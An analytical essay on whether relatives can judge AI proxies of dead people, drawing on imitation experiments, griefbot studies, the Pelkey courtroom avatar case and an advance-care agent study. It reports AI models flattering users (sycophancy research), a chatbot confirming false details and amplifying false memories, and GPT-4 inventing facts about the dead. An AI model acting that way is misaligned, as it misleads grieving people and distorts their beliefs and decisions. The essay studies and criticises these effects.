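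The relatives' task is also harder because they see only one reply. The experts could compare Dennett's answer with the imitations side by side, and Guo and colleagues' judges could make a similar comparison. The daughter who asks about the house can't see what her father would really have written, so she has to compare the reply with her memory of him.

According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, one advantage of choosing Dennett over someone like Kant was that he was alive and could say what he thought of the generated answers. He died in 2024. People can still ask a model of Dennett new questions, but they can't test whether readers can tell its answers from his, because he can't answer the same questions.

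### The wrong voice and the wrong wish

Judges in these experiments mostly had to decide who had written something. One misplaced emoji could reveal that a model wrote it, even if every opinion in it was accurate. A mourner already knows that a machine wrote the reply, and needs to decide whether the person would have given the same advice.

These two skills may be largely unrelated. In the all-human rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, most groups relied on word choice, typing habits such as misspellings and emojis, and how diligent or outgoing someone seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. The elephant topic gave them few chances to, but Shi and colleagues' judges often had personal topics and still accepted the camera.

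Suppose the father's proxy answers 20 questions about what he would have wanted, and 4 of the answers are wrong. The daughter rejects 5 of the 20 because the phrasing isn't like him. If odd phrasing is equally common in right and wrong answers, she will on average reject 1 of the 4 wrong ones. That leaves 15 answers she trusts, of which 3 are wrong. Her check has left the error rate at 20% but given her more confidence in the remaining answers. If the proxy's builder then fixes the phrasing, she will accept all 20 answers, including the 4 wrong ones.

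Newer models probably make this worse. The four experiments used GPT-3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, small open models from Meta and Alibaba, and a few prompted models from 2024, all of which are now old. Later models are likely to write more like the person, so relatives will notice fewer phrases that sound wrong. Later models may also make fewer mistakes about the person's wishes, but the digital twin experiments give much less reason to expect a large improvement in that.

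The judges were also looking for a fake, which should have made them harder to fool than ordinary users. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people in everyday conversation tend to assume others are who they claim to be. None of the experiments selected judges who were grieving, and grief may change what people notice.

Still, the comments about character suggest that recognition has some bearing on wishes. How easily someone gives in affects what they would agree to, so the friend who expected the author to push back had noticed something more relevant than a wrong emoji. A proxy that never objects will seem to approve of almost any plan. If the daughter's father argued with everyone and his proxy agrees with each of her ideas about the house, she has good reason to distrust its advice, though she still won't know what he would have advised.

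## What bereaved users accept, and why errors pass

Mourners usually want a conversation with a griefbot to go well, so they may overlook errors that a judge looking for a fake would catch.

### Twenty minutes with each ghost

Manning and colleagues recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 through social media and word of mouth. Each chose one dead relative or friend. Ten chose a grandparent, and nobody chose a partner or a child. Some of the deaths had happened within the past year and others more than 20 years earlier.

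During a video call, participants chatted by text with two versions of that person for about 20 minutes each, in varying order. One wrote in the first person and the other in the third, like a family archivist. A researcher with the camera off operated both versions, pasting each message into ChatGPT, checking and lightly editing GPT-4's reply, and copying it into the chat, which took 60 to 90 seconds per message. Participants had met this operator at the start, when another researcher told them the system was a simulation.

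GPT-4 had little information beyond each participant's short description, and it sometimes made up facts about the dead person. These errors didn't seem to affect participants' overall experience, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?* Brubaker said in the article that a chatbot might not know exactly when a grandmother was born, but a bit of her slang could still be "extremely impactful".

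Participants were harder to please about vocabulary. The man who objected to "champ" agreed that the chatbot had his stepfather's background right, but after that greeting he "just couldn't get back into it". Another participant's grandmother used to call her "mija", a Spanish endearment, and the model added other Spanish phrases that her grandmother would never have used. The participant took them "with a grain of salt" and carried on. A third found the replies too long and dry, more like email than texting.

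Some of the lines that moved people most contained hardly any information about the dead person. One participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how the bot had come up with it, but the question would suit many recently bereaved people. Another participant told his grandfather's ghost that he didn't know if he was on the right path, and asked what his grandfather would tell him. The reply described what the old man would have said, and he answered, "That sounds like him." He could recognize his grandfather's manner, but the advice itself was less reliable because the model was working from a short description and probably filled in the rest from what grandfathers in general are like.

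One participant found the third-person version more like her grandmother than the first-person one, because her grandmother used to talk at people instead of with them. The resemblance was accidental, because the researchers didn't know this about her grandmother and had only told the model to narrate.

Manning and colleagues conclude that participants put emotional accuracy ahead of factual accuracy. But anyone who knew the person could easily notice a word they wouldn't have used, whereas noticing a factual error required knowing the correct fact. Participants often asked about things they had forgotten or had never learned. A man who asks about his grandfather's college years because he doesn't know what they were like can't tell whether the answer is wrong. So some of the participants' apparent indifference to facts may have been an inability to check them. To separate the two, the researchers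 would have needed to count the false statements participants could recognize and see how many of those they accepted.

Everyone in the study was also willing to try a griefbot, and the operator could replace replies that didn't fit the conversation. Nobody came back for a second session. The most enthusiastic participant said she was getting "the closure I needed so bad", but in different places the paper says she had lost her grandmother, her mother or her sister.

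### People who were already using one

Anna Xygkou, Wan-Jou She and others interviewed ten people who were using chatbots to cope with a death, according to Undark's *Do ‘Griefbots’ Help Mourners Deal With Loss?* Five talked to a simulation of the person they had lost, and the others talked to characters in different roles, such as a friend. Most used the chatbots for less than a year, mainly to get through the first and most intense stage of grief.

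The interviewees knew they were talking to a chatbot and didn't mind. Xygkou says they suspended their disbelief. A participant in Manning and colleagues' study described something similar: "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you'".

The two studies together cover only 21 people who talked to a simulation of someone they had lost, and Xygkou and She had trouble finding their ten. Interviews can show that users found the conversations helpful but not that the replies were true, because the interviewees usually had no more access to the dead person's thoughts than the model did. Xygkou's co-author She advises that bereaved people should by no means trust the bots, whatever comfort they find in them.

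### How a wrong answer gets past

In a hypothetical case, a man lived an hour from his brother and never visited. After the man's death, his brother asks the proxy whether the man ever wanted to see him, and the reply is "Every week. I was too ashamed about the money." The reply is false, because the man didn't care.

The brother has no true answer to check the reply against, and neither did the participants in Manning and colleagues' study who asked about things they had never known. This is the best-supported reason why errors go unnoticed.

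Users may also accept a false reply because it sounds like the dead man. The "champ" incident shows that wording can affect acceptance, since one wrong word spoiled a reply whose facts were right. The invented facts that participants let pass are consistent with this explanation, as is the case of the friend in Shi and colleagues' experiment who accepted an invented camera because the style was right. Nobody seems to have tested it directly by giving mourners the same false statement in a familiar style and in a neutral one.

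He might badly want the reply to be true. Manning and colleagues describe their ghosts as illusions that participants actively sustained. When a reply jarred, some participants took a break or changed the subject to try to restore the conversation. One woman's grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, and the woman thanked the ghost for keeping the promise. Whether people would also accept a particular falsehood because they hoped for it is still a matter of conjecture. Some may be just as ready to accept what they dread, like a guilty son who has always expected to hear that his father never forgave him.

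Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a real quarrel with an agreeable model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more.

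These were ordinary assistants, and a builder can instruct a griefbot to disagree with its user. But if the daughter types "You'd have wanted me to sell, wouldn't you, Dad?", a model with this tendency will tend to agree, whatever her father thought. She may also like it better for agreeing. A company that depends on monthly subscriptions would then have little reason to correct the tendency, though this is a guess about companies.

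Finally, the exchange may alter the memory the brother would use to judge later replies. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime. Some then answered a chatbot's questions, a few of which assumed details that weren't in the video. When participants went along with a false detail, the chatbot confirmed it and elaborated. The chatbot group formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group that had no interview, and about 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same misleading questions in a survey. Participants still had the false memories a week later.

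Pictures can also create false memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed participants photographs and later showed some participants altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from the altered photographs formed roughly twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again.

Both experiments used material that participants had just seen for the first time, and the researchers tried to mislead them. A woman's memories of forty years with her husband are probably harder to change. The brother is more vulnerable because he has few memories of those twenty years to weigh against a vivid story about shame and money. If he later comes to remember that his brother once looked ashamed at a wedding, that memory will seem to confirm the proxy's story. No experiment described here tested griefbot users in this way, so the size of the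 risk is unknown.

### A blind test of mediums

People were paying mediums to hear from the dead long before language models existed, and researchers have tested whether these clients can tell a reading about their own relatives from one about somebody else's. In *Testing Alleged Mediumship* (2005), Ciarán O'Keeffe and Richard Wiseman had five professional mediums each give a reading for each of five people, called sitters, without seeing or talking to them. The sitters then rated how well the statements in the readings applied to them, without knowing which readings were meant for them. They didn't rate their own readings reliably higher than the others.

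In an ordinary sitting, the client knows the message is for her. When the medium mentions an older man with chest trouble, she searches her memory for one and usually finds him. She sincerely feels that the reading fits, but she might have felt the same about her neighbor's reading, and only the blind comparison can test for that.

Researchers could do the same with griefbots. Six participants in Manning and colleagues' study chose a grandmother. Each could have rated replies from all six grandmothers' ghosts, with names and places removed, without being told which ghost was their own grandmother's. If participants rated their own grandmother's replies no higher than the others, their approval would show only that the replies sounded like a grandmother in general.

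A proxy built from real messages would probably do better than the mediums, because it starts with information about the person and they had none. But it might pass just by matching the person's style. To test whether relatives can recognize a person's wishes, researchers would first have to put all the replies into the same plain wording.

### What acceptance is worth

Relatives' approval can still be evidence that a proxy's answer is right, but the evidence may be weak. In an invented example, a proxy answers 400 questions about what a dead man wanted and gets 75% of them right. His relatives accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, because the wrong ones sound like him too. They therefore accept 270 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so about 79% of the answers they accept are right, compared with 75% of all the answers.

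| | Right | Wrong | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Accepted by the relatives | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| Rejected by the relatives | 30 | 30 | 50% |

The relatives' acceptance of an answer raises the chance that it is right only from 75% to 79%, though they may feel that they have checked it thoroughly.

Bereaved users learn more from the answers they reject than from those they accept, because half of the rejected answers are wrong. But they reject only 60 of 400 answers, and 30 of those are true.

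The usefulness of the relatives' approval depends on the gap between the rates at which they accept right and wrong answers. If they accepted only 20% of wrong answers, an accepted answer would be right 93% of the time. They might manage this for facts they know well, such as where the man was married. Now suppose the builder improves the voice until they accept 97% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The proxy would have more satisfied users than before, but an accepted answer would be right 75% of the time, to the nearest percentage point, and their approval would be almost no evidence that an answer is right.

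Asking a second relative helps a little. If the man's widow and his sister judged independently at the original rates, an answer that both accepted would be right 83% of the time. They have probably told each other the same stories about him for years, so the true figure would be lower. All these rates are invented. Nobody has measured how often bereaved people accept wrong answers about a dead person's wishes, because that would require knowing which answers were wrong.

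### Christopher Pelkey's statement

An Arizona court had to decide how much weight to give a dead man's simulated words. In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, 37, at a red light near Phoenix after Pelkey got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car. Before the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, was struggling to write the statement a victim's family may make to the judge. She told NPR she could hear "his voice in my head", according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025).

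His sister wrote a script for him instead. ABC News' *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona* describes how her husband and a friend, who had experience making avatars, used software to imitate his voice from a video clip and build his likeness from a single photograph. Although the avatar couldn't answer questions, the case is useful because it separates a relative's guess about the dead from the effect of hearing that guess in the dead person's voice.

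When Wales guessed what Chris would have said, she tried to set aside her own opinions about forgiving the shooter. She thought it important "not to make Chris say what I was feeling", according to the ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. The family wanted the maximum sentence, but she had the avatar tell Horcasitas that the two men could have been friends in another life, and that Chris believed in forgiveness. Relatives who predict a patient's wishes tend to project their own, but Wales deliberately wrote something she didn't feel.

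She may well have been right about her brother, Pelkey. State lawyers later argued that the avatar's words were consistent with a statement Pelkey himself had written, which his brother read to the court. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), an unsigned article that quotes the appeal ruling at length.

The judge, Todd Lang, knew he was watching an AI recreation, since the avatar introduced itself at the start of the video as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". Lang told the family that they had allowed Pelkey to speak from his heart "as you saw it", which acknowledges that the view was theirs. But he also said that he "loved that AI", that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character he had heard about that day, and that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. In those remarks, Lang treated the forgiveness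 Wales had written as Pelkey's own and took the lack of a demand in her script as evidence of what Pelkey didn't demand.

Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, while prosecutors had asked for nine. But Lang let a sentence for a second offense run at the same time, so Horcasitas would serve less time in total than the state had requested, according to Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*. It is therefore hard to tell how the video influenced Lang. The words of forgiveness might have made him more lenient, but Wales wanted to humanize her brother, and a judge who has just watched a likeable man speak may punish his killer more heavily.

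On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas's lawyer, Kristen Reller, had argued that the video didn't disclose who wrote the words, that no evidence showed they reflected Pelkey's views, and that the video gave them an authenticity they wouldn't have had if a relative had read them aloud. Prosecutors replied that the video accurately represented Pelkey's character and that Lang hadn't considered it when he set the sentence. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports both sides' arguments.

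The three appeal judges wrote that the video depicted thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". They said it erased the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice and opinions. They couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it played a role. The video also presented the avatar as "a true representation" of Pelkey, and Bot Mutiny quotes the judges' view that "no disclaimer could cure that error". They did not object to the genuine footage of him that the family had included.

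The ruling doesn't depend on Wales having guessed wrong. She has said she is prepared to read the same words herself at a new hearing. If she does, the judge will hear the guess from the person who made it, and he can ask himself how well she knew her brother and what she might want from the court. Those questions are harder to keep in mind while her brother appears to be talking.

The case is weaker evidence of what Lang believed. The family's lawyers point out that nine relatives and friends had already addressed him, so he had heard about Pelkey's character from people who knew him. The ruling also may not stand, since prosecutors were appealing to the state Supreme Court by late October 2026, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026).

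### Where the defence of comfort stops

Defenders of griefbots can reply that most users aren't presenting a bot's words in court. A man who writes letters to his dead wife doesn't expect a reliable answer, and nobody checks a dream about her for accuracy. Spitale and Germani cite earlier work in which nearly 96% of people kept up a bond with the dead through things like dreams or talking at a grave. They suggest that using a griefbot might be a similar ritual, so long as the mourner remains aware that it is artificial. Xygkou's interviewees did remain aware of this. On this view, the closure one participant found was real, regardless of what GPT-4 had invented.

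A proxy used for comfort seems to need only to sound like the dead person. If a widower types "goodnight" to his wife's proxy and it replies "goodnight, love", the worst likely error is that it uses the wrong pet name.

But users can know that a reply comes from a machine and still believe what it tells them about the person. The daughter can know that software produced "wait until spring" and still wait, because she thinks the software is a fair guide to her father. Spitale and Germani describe a "blind spot" in which users start to give the replies the authority of the person. Judge Lang's remarks suggest that a professional can do this within minutes of a disclosure.

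The defence therefore no longer applies when an answer guides a decision. The daughter could still treat the reply like a tip from a stranger, since waiting is a good idea if houses on her street do sell for more in spring, whoever suggests it. But if she waits because she believes her father wanted that, or tells her mother that he did, her reason is only as good as the proxy's account of his wishes. Her sense that the reply sounded like him is a weak test of that account.

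It also stops when an answer changes what people believe about the dead, even if nobody acts on it. One of Manning and colleagues' participants had a brother who was still asking, "How could she do this to me?" months after a death. She thought he could become addicted to trying to work it out, and that "no answer would ever be enough". A proxy would give him an answer every time he asked, but unless the dead woman had explained herself in her messages, it would be making up her motives each time.

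Such beliefs can spread beyond the family. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, made an AI re-creation of him as part of their campaign for gun control, and the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it publicly in 2025. His parents may have represented him faithfully, but viewers who never met him cannot tell, and for many of them the re-creation will be most of what they know about his opinions.

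A kind falsehood about the dead sometimes hurts nobody, but it can also wrong someone who is still alive. The brother who reads "I was too ashamed about the money" may be happier for the rest of his life. The model could as easily have produced "I wanted to come, but my wife wouldn't hear of it," which would comfort him just as much but blame a living woman who may never have objected to a visit and can't prove it now.

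## Testing a proxy before the person dies

While the person is alive, he can judge a proxy better than his relatives can, because he can answer the same questions himself. Relatives can only compare the proxy's answers with their memories of him.

Showing someone their proxy isn't enough to test it. Justin Harrison began building a "virtual mom" while his mother was dying of cancer. She saw the result and approved it, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Δημιούργησε τη νεκρή μητέρα του με AI και τώρα της μιλάει*, and he still has it four years after her death. Her approval matters for consent, but she couldn't have learned from a demonstration how often the proxy would answer as she would when he asked questions he hadn't thought of yet.

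### A hundred sealed answers

Suppose the father who quarreled with his son had agreed to a proper test in his last year. His family writes 100 yes-or-no questions they might one day want to ask him. He answers them alone, and a friend keeps his answers away from the proxy's builder. The proxy then answers the same questions, and the family counts how many answers match.

Suppose the proxy's answers match the person's on 80 of the 100 questions. Its true accuracy could be higher or lower, because these questions are only a sample of what the family might ask. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, and going about two standard errors either side of 80% gives a range of 72% to 88%. Wilson's method, which is slightly better, gives 71% to 87%. Ranges calculated this way include the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Asking four times as many questions would only halve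 the width of the range. With 400 questions and the same match rate, it would run from 76% to 84%.

The calculation depends on the 100 questions being a random sample of the ones the family will later ask, and they probably aren't. If 90 are about money, food and politics and 10 are about his son, the proxy might get 76 of the 90 right but only 4 of the 10. The range for questions about the son would then be 17% to 69%, which is too wide to be much use. If the family was too polite to ask about the son at all, a score of 80 wouldn't measure how well the proxy answers questions about him.

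The builder can also spoil the test by correcting the 20 mistakes and rerunning the same questions. The score will rise even if the proxy is no better on other questions, so the friend should keep a second set of answers in reserve.

The daughter can take the test too. She first predicts her father's answers, then marks each of the proxy's replies as right or wrong before seeing what he wrote. This would measure how often she accepts a wrong answer, which nobody can measure once he is dead. If she accepts 15 of the proxy's 20 mistakes, the family will know not to rely on her sense of what sounds like him.

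So far the test covers only his first answers. To get closer to his considered wishes, the family could give him the relevant facts and a week to think. He then sees his own answer and the proxy's for each question, in the same plain wording and without labels, and marks what he now endorses. He'll remember some of his answers, so removing the labels only partly hides which are his. Suppose he withdraws 6 of the 80 answers they shared, and prefers the proxy's answer on 5 of the other 20. The proxy now matches him on 79 questions instead of 80, but the family has learned of 6 subjects on which relying on his messages would have misled everyone.

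But he can only reflect on what people tell him. If his wife is still too embarrassed to mention the loan, he'll say again after a week's thought that his son is a thief, and the test will count that as the correct answer.

### Fifteen people and their proxies

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this test for one medical decision. The system, ACPAgent, used GPT-4o to recommend whether its owner should receive CPR. The 15 participants were aged 41 to 68, and most had seen a life-limiting illness in themselves or someone close to them. They were doing advance care planning, that is, deciding about future treatment while still able to.

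Participants first watched a short video and read a sheet of facts, including that CPR succeeds in fewer than 5% of people with end-stage chronic illness. They picked the activities and goals that mattered to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. Then, in each of five scenarios, they chose for or against CPR and gave a reason before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasoning. They recorded whether they agreed and what the agent had missed, and the system added these comments to the prompt for the next scenario.

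Participants reported agreeing with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations, which is the published agreement rate of 86.7%. But in 9 of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. The agent matched participants' independent choices in 56 of the 75 cases, or 75%.

Sim and colleagues list every choice, so readers can compare the agent with a crude rule of accepting CPR in the first two scenarios, where the outlook was better, and refusing it in the other three.

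| Scenario | Participants who chose CPR | Agent matched | Crude rule matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable infection | 12 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, 1–2 years left | 8 of 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 of 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Nursing home, money tight | 6 of 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Weeks left, relatives disagree | 3 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 32 of 75 | 56 | 53 |

With all the personal information, the agent got three more matches than a rule that used none. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because it's easy to pick a good rule once the answers are known. The agent did clearly better in the two scenarios that divided people most, where personal information ought to help. But it did little better than chance in the scenario about a patient bedbound after chemotherapy. It also showed no sign of improving from one round to the next, although the scenarios were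 too different to test that properly.

Three agents matched their owners in all five scenarios, but five scenarios are far too few to show whose proxy is good. If every agent had the same 75% chance of matching its owner each time, about 24% of them, or three or four out of 15, would get a perfect score by luck.

### Agreeing with an answer on the screen

The gap between 75% and 86.7% comes entirely from people who chose one option and then accepted their agent's recommendation of another. A 51-year-old man who had never heard of advance care planning chose the opposite of his agent's recommendation in three scenarios, then agreed with the recommendation each time. By the published measure, his agent was right in all five scenarios, though it had predicted his choice in only two.

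He may have been right to change his mind. The agent explained each recommendation using the goals he had entered, and Sim and colleagues suggest that this reasoning helped people reflect on their own views. One woman told them, "I don't know how to speak for myself", and said that the bot gave her words for what she was feeling. If so, some of the nine reversals are the kind of informed reflection that a test should look for.

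The recommendation may instead have persuaded people. It was fluent and arrived just after they had struggled with a hard question. The researchers had also introduced it as personalized, which they acknowledge may have increased trust. They list anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first answer one sees, as another possible influence. One participant complained that the bot was "very agreeable" and should have challenged him more.

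The published results can't show which of these explanations is right, but a small change to the design could. The researchers could show some participants the opposite recommendation, with equally good reasons drawn from the same goals. If people accepted it just as often, their agreement would be very weak evidence of what they wanted. Asking everyone again two weeks later, without the agent, would show which changes lasted.

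The workshops were better than most tests of digital twins in one way, because participants knew something about the treatment before they chose. Even so, one woman said the scenarios left out what she most needed to know. She would accept CPR if she could assume she'd return to normal, but not if she would end up "with a tube in ICU" until she died. A yes-or-no answer from her is only useful if the question includes the outcome.

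One participant watched her agent recommend CPR even though she had refused it. She said her confidence in the agent would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it.

### A draft that the person signs

A living person can also correct a prediction as well as grade it. Earp and colleagues describe Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a predictor could "auto-fill" an advance directive, which the person would then edit and approve, with their family if they wished. Milian and Bhattacharyya proposed a similar living will.

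While the man is alive, the model's prediction can serve as a draft for him to correct or sign. If the draft refuses CPR and he wants it, crossing that out takes him a minute. If he reads the draft, thinks it over and signs, then refusing CPR is his decision, and it no longer matters whether the model would have predicted it correctly without him. The objection that a proxy for the dead offers a prediction rather than a choice doesn't apply to a document he has adopted as his own.

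Testing a proxy this way works as well outside medicine. The father's proxy might draft a letter containing the line "Your brother will never live in this house", because he once wrote that. Seeing it in a letter to his whole family, he might cross it out and write "Let your mother decide." That correction would be more useful to his family than any number of plausible replies from the proxy after his death.

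A person may sign a drafted directive without really reading it. In the ACPAgent workshops, the agent went against participants' own choices 19 times, and they accepted its version in 9 of those cases. If people treated a draft directive the same way, someone whose draft had 10 entries contrary to what he would have chosen unprompted would keep four or five of them. Some of those might be improvements, but nobody could tell from the signature. It seems safer to have him answer the gravest questions on a blank form and show him the model's version afterwards, as the workshops did. The model could then be most useful for finding questions he hasn't considered and conflicts between his answers.

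More directives might not improve care, either. Earp and colleagues hope that automatic drafts would get more people to complete a directive, but they also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences medical decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match the patient's goals. Doctors often can't find the document, and relatives can fail to pass on what they know. One man in the workshops said his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her final hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. A signed directive might have helped him if someone had given it to the doctor.

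### What a proxy can decline to answer

No directive covers everything, so some families will still want a proxy that answers new questions. The simplest safeguard is to have it decline to answer when the record doesn't contain enough evidence.

Visitors to a technology event in Chicago queued to ask RichieBot questions, and it reportedly told them when it didn't know the answer. The owner of a Chicago marketing company built it to imitate his late father, Richard, a former adman and entertainment producer who left five binders of work papers, including client notes and an unfinished book. Reporter.gr, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, writes that the son gave all 17,500 pages to Anthropic's Claude. Nineteen people worked on the project for six months, at a cost of $150,000, partly to show potential clients what the company could do.

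That is encouraging, but it describes a demonstration, not a measurement. To judge the safeguard, we would need to know how often RichieBot declined when the binders held no answer, and how often its answers were right. Visitors at a technology event could rarely check either. It is also much easier to decline a question about a client Richard never met than to recognize that 17,500 pages of work papers contain plenty about his opinions but almost nothing about whether he forgave someone.

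The project included a personality check, in which a psychologist compared the bot with a profile of Richard based on a survey of 11 people close to him, including cousins, friends and former clients. The bot came across as more extraverted than Richard and lacked his humor. Most griefbot builders do less checking than this, but the profile was based on how other people saw Richard. If he had filled in the questionnaire himself, the psychologist could also have compared the bot with his own answers.

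A test while the person is alive can set how confident a proxy must be to answer. Suppose the father's proxy attaches a confidence to each of its 100 test answers, and the family finds that 54 of the 60 answers with the highest confidence were right, but only 26 of the other 40. If the proxy answers only when its confidence is that high, its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but it withholds 26 correct answers. That seems acceptable for a question about dividing an inheritance. The strictest version answers only with passages from the record, as Marchegiani's retriever does.

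A proxy could answer every question and report how sure it is of each answer. The test can then check whether about 80% of the answers it labels 80% are right. This takes a lot of questions, because if 16 of 20 such answers are right, the true figure could still be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The proxy should give its confidence as a number, because people may misread words. An article by Mayank Kejriwal, listed on Fortune's *Chatbots* page, reports that chatbots mean 80% by "likely" while people hear 65%. The number should appear in a caption, outside the imitation. People don't attach percentages to their wishes when they talk, so a builder who cares about style will be tempted to remove it.

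The family could block subjects on which the proxy did badly or which the test never covered. In the father's case, they would allow questions about money and block questions about his son. But "should we sell the house?" is about both. A filter that classifies it as a question about property will allow it, and one that blocks every question related to the family will block most of what they want to ask.

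How long a proxy should run depends on what the family wants from it. In the earlier invented example, a man has a 3% chance each year of changing his mind on any question, so a proxy that starts at 80% accuracy falls below 70% after about six and a half years. But the test only narrowed the starting accuracy to between 71% and 87%. A proxy that starts at 71% falls below 70% within a year, while one that starts at 87% takes about ten years. So even with an assumed rate of change, a test of 100 questions isn't enough to work out precisely when the proxy will fall below 70%.

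An expiry date makes more sense for advice about the present than for questions about what the person thought when he died. The builder could switch off new advice after a few years and leave the archive open. Workshop participants saw that a proxy could also become outdated while the person was alive. One woman wanted a "buddy" that would change with her as she aged, but she worried about an agent that never stopped learning and still preferred the stability of a legal document.

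The sealed answers remain useful after the death. When the company replaces the base model, the builder can put the father's 100 questions to the new version and see whether it still gets 80 right. A lower score can show that the update has made the proxy worse at representing the man who took the test, though the test can't show what he would think by then. It works only if nobody has added his answers to the record, which will be tempting because they are the clearest statements of his wishes that the family has. A reasonable compromise would be to give the family his answers on serious matters and keep the rest sealed.

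### Why a will needs witnesses

The law has dealt for centuries with people who can't be asked what they meant. Under England's Wills Act of 1837, a person makes a will by signing a written document in front of two witnesses. Most American states have similar rules, although many also accept an unwitnessed will in the person's own handwriting.

In *Classification of Gratuitous Transfers* (1941), the legal scholars Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson explained what such formalities are for. The ceremony makes the person realize that they are deciding something and not just talking. The signed paper and the witnesses provide evidence, which matters especially because the person will be dead and unable to testify when anyone disputes the will. The witnesses may also protect the person from pressure or fraud during the signing.

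A proxy's reply has none of these safeguards. The father who wrote "Your brother will never live in this house" was angry and did not know that software would later treat his message as an instruction. Nobody witnessed the sentence the model composed from it. Whoever types the question can also steer the answer, with no one present to object.

Courts have thrown out wills over a small mistake in the signing, even when the will plainly said what the person wanted. John Langbein criticized this practice in *Substantial Compliance with the Wills Act* (1975), arguing that a court should accept a defective will if the document clearly expresses the person's intent and its form still serves the purposes of the rules. Even that more generous approach wouldn't help a proxy, because Langbein wanted to rescue documents that people had meant as their wills, and the father didn't mean a reply generated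 after his funeral as a will or anything else.

A proxy may help with a valid but unclear will if it finds evidence of what the person meant. Suppose the father left "the house" to his daughter, there are two houses, and the family asks the proxy which one he meant. If it finds a letter to her in which he calls the cottage "your house", the letter is good evidence, and anyone can read it. If it produces only the reply "I meant the cottage", the family has a guess from a proxy controlled by someone with a stake in the answer.

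Under the strict rule, some real wishes go unenforced. A man who texts his son "the house is yours" and dies that night may have meant it. The law mostly allows this to avoid enforcing wishes that the dead never had. A family makes the same tradeoff when it sets a proxy to decline doubtful questions.

One ACPAgent participant reached a similar view. She trusted the agent because she had trained it, but she also wanted another person to see that she had gone through the process. "It's just so cold when it's just me and the bot," she said.

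A living person can also set rules for the proxy itself. According to Reporter.gr, Lilian Edwards, a professor of law and technology at Newcastle University, told the Wall Street Journal that people should state how they want others to handle their digital information after they die. The father could write down whether he wants a proxy, which messages a builder may use, what subjects the proxy may cover and when it must stop. He could then sign the page in front of two neighbors.
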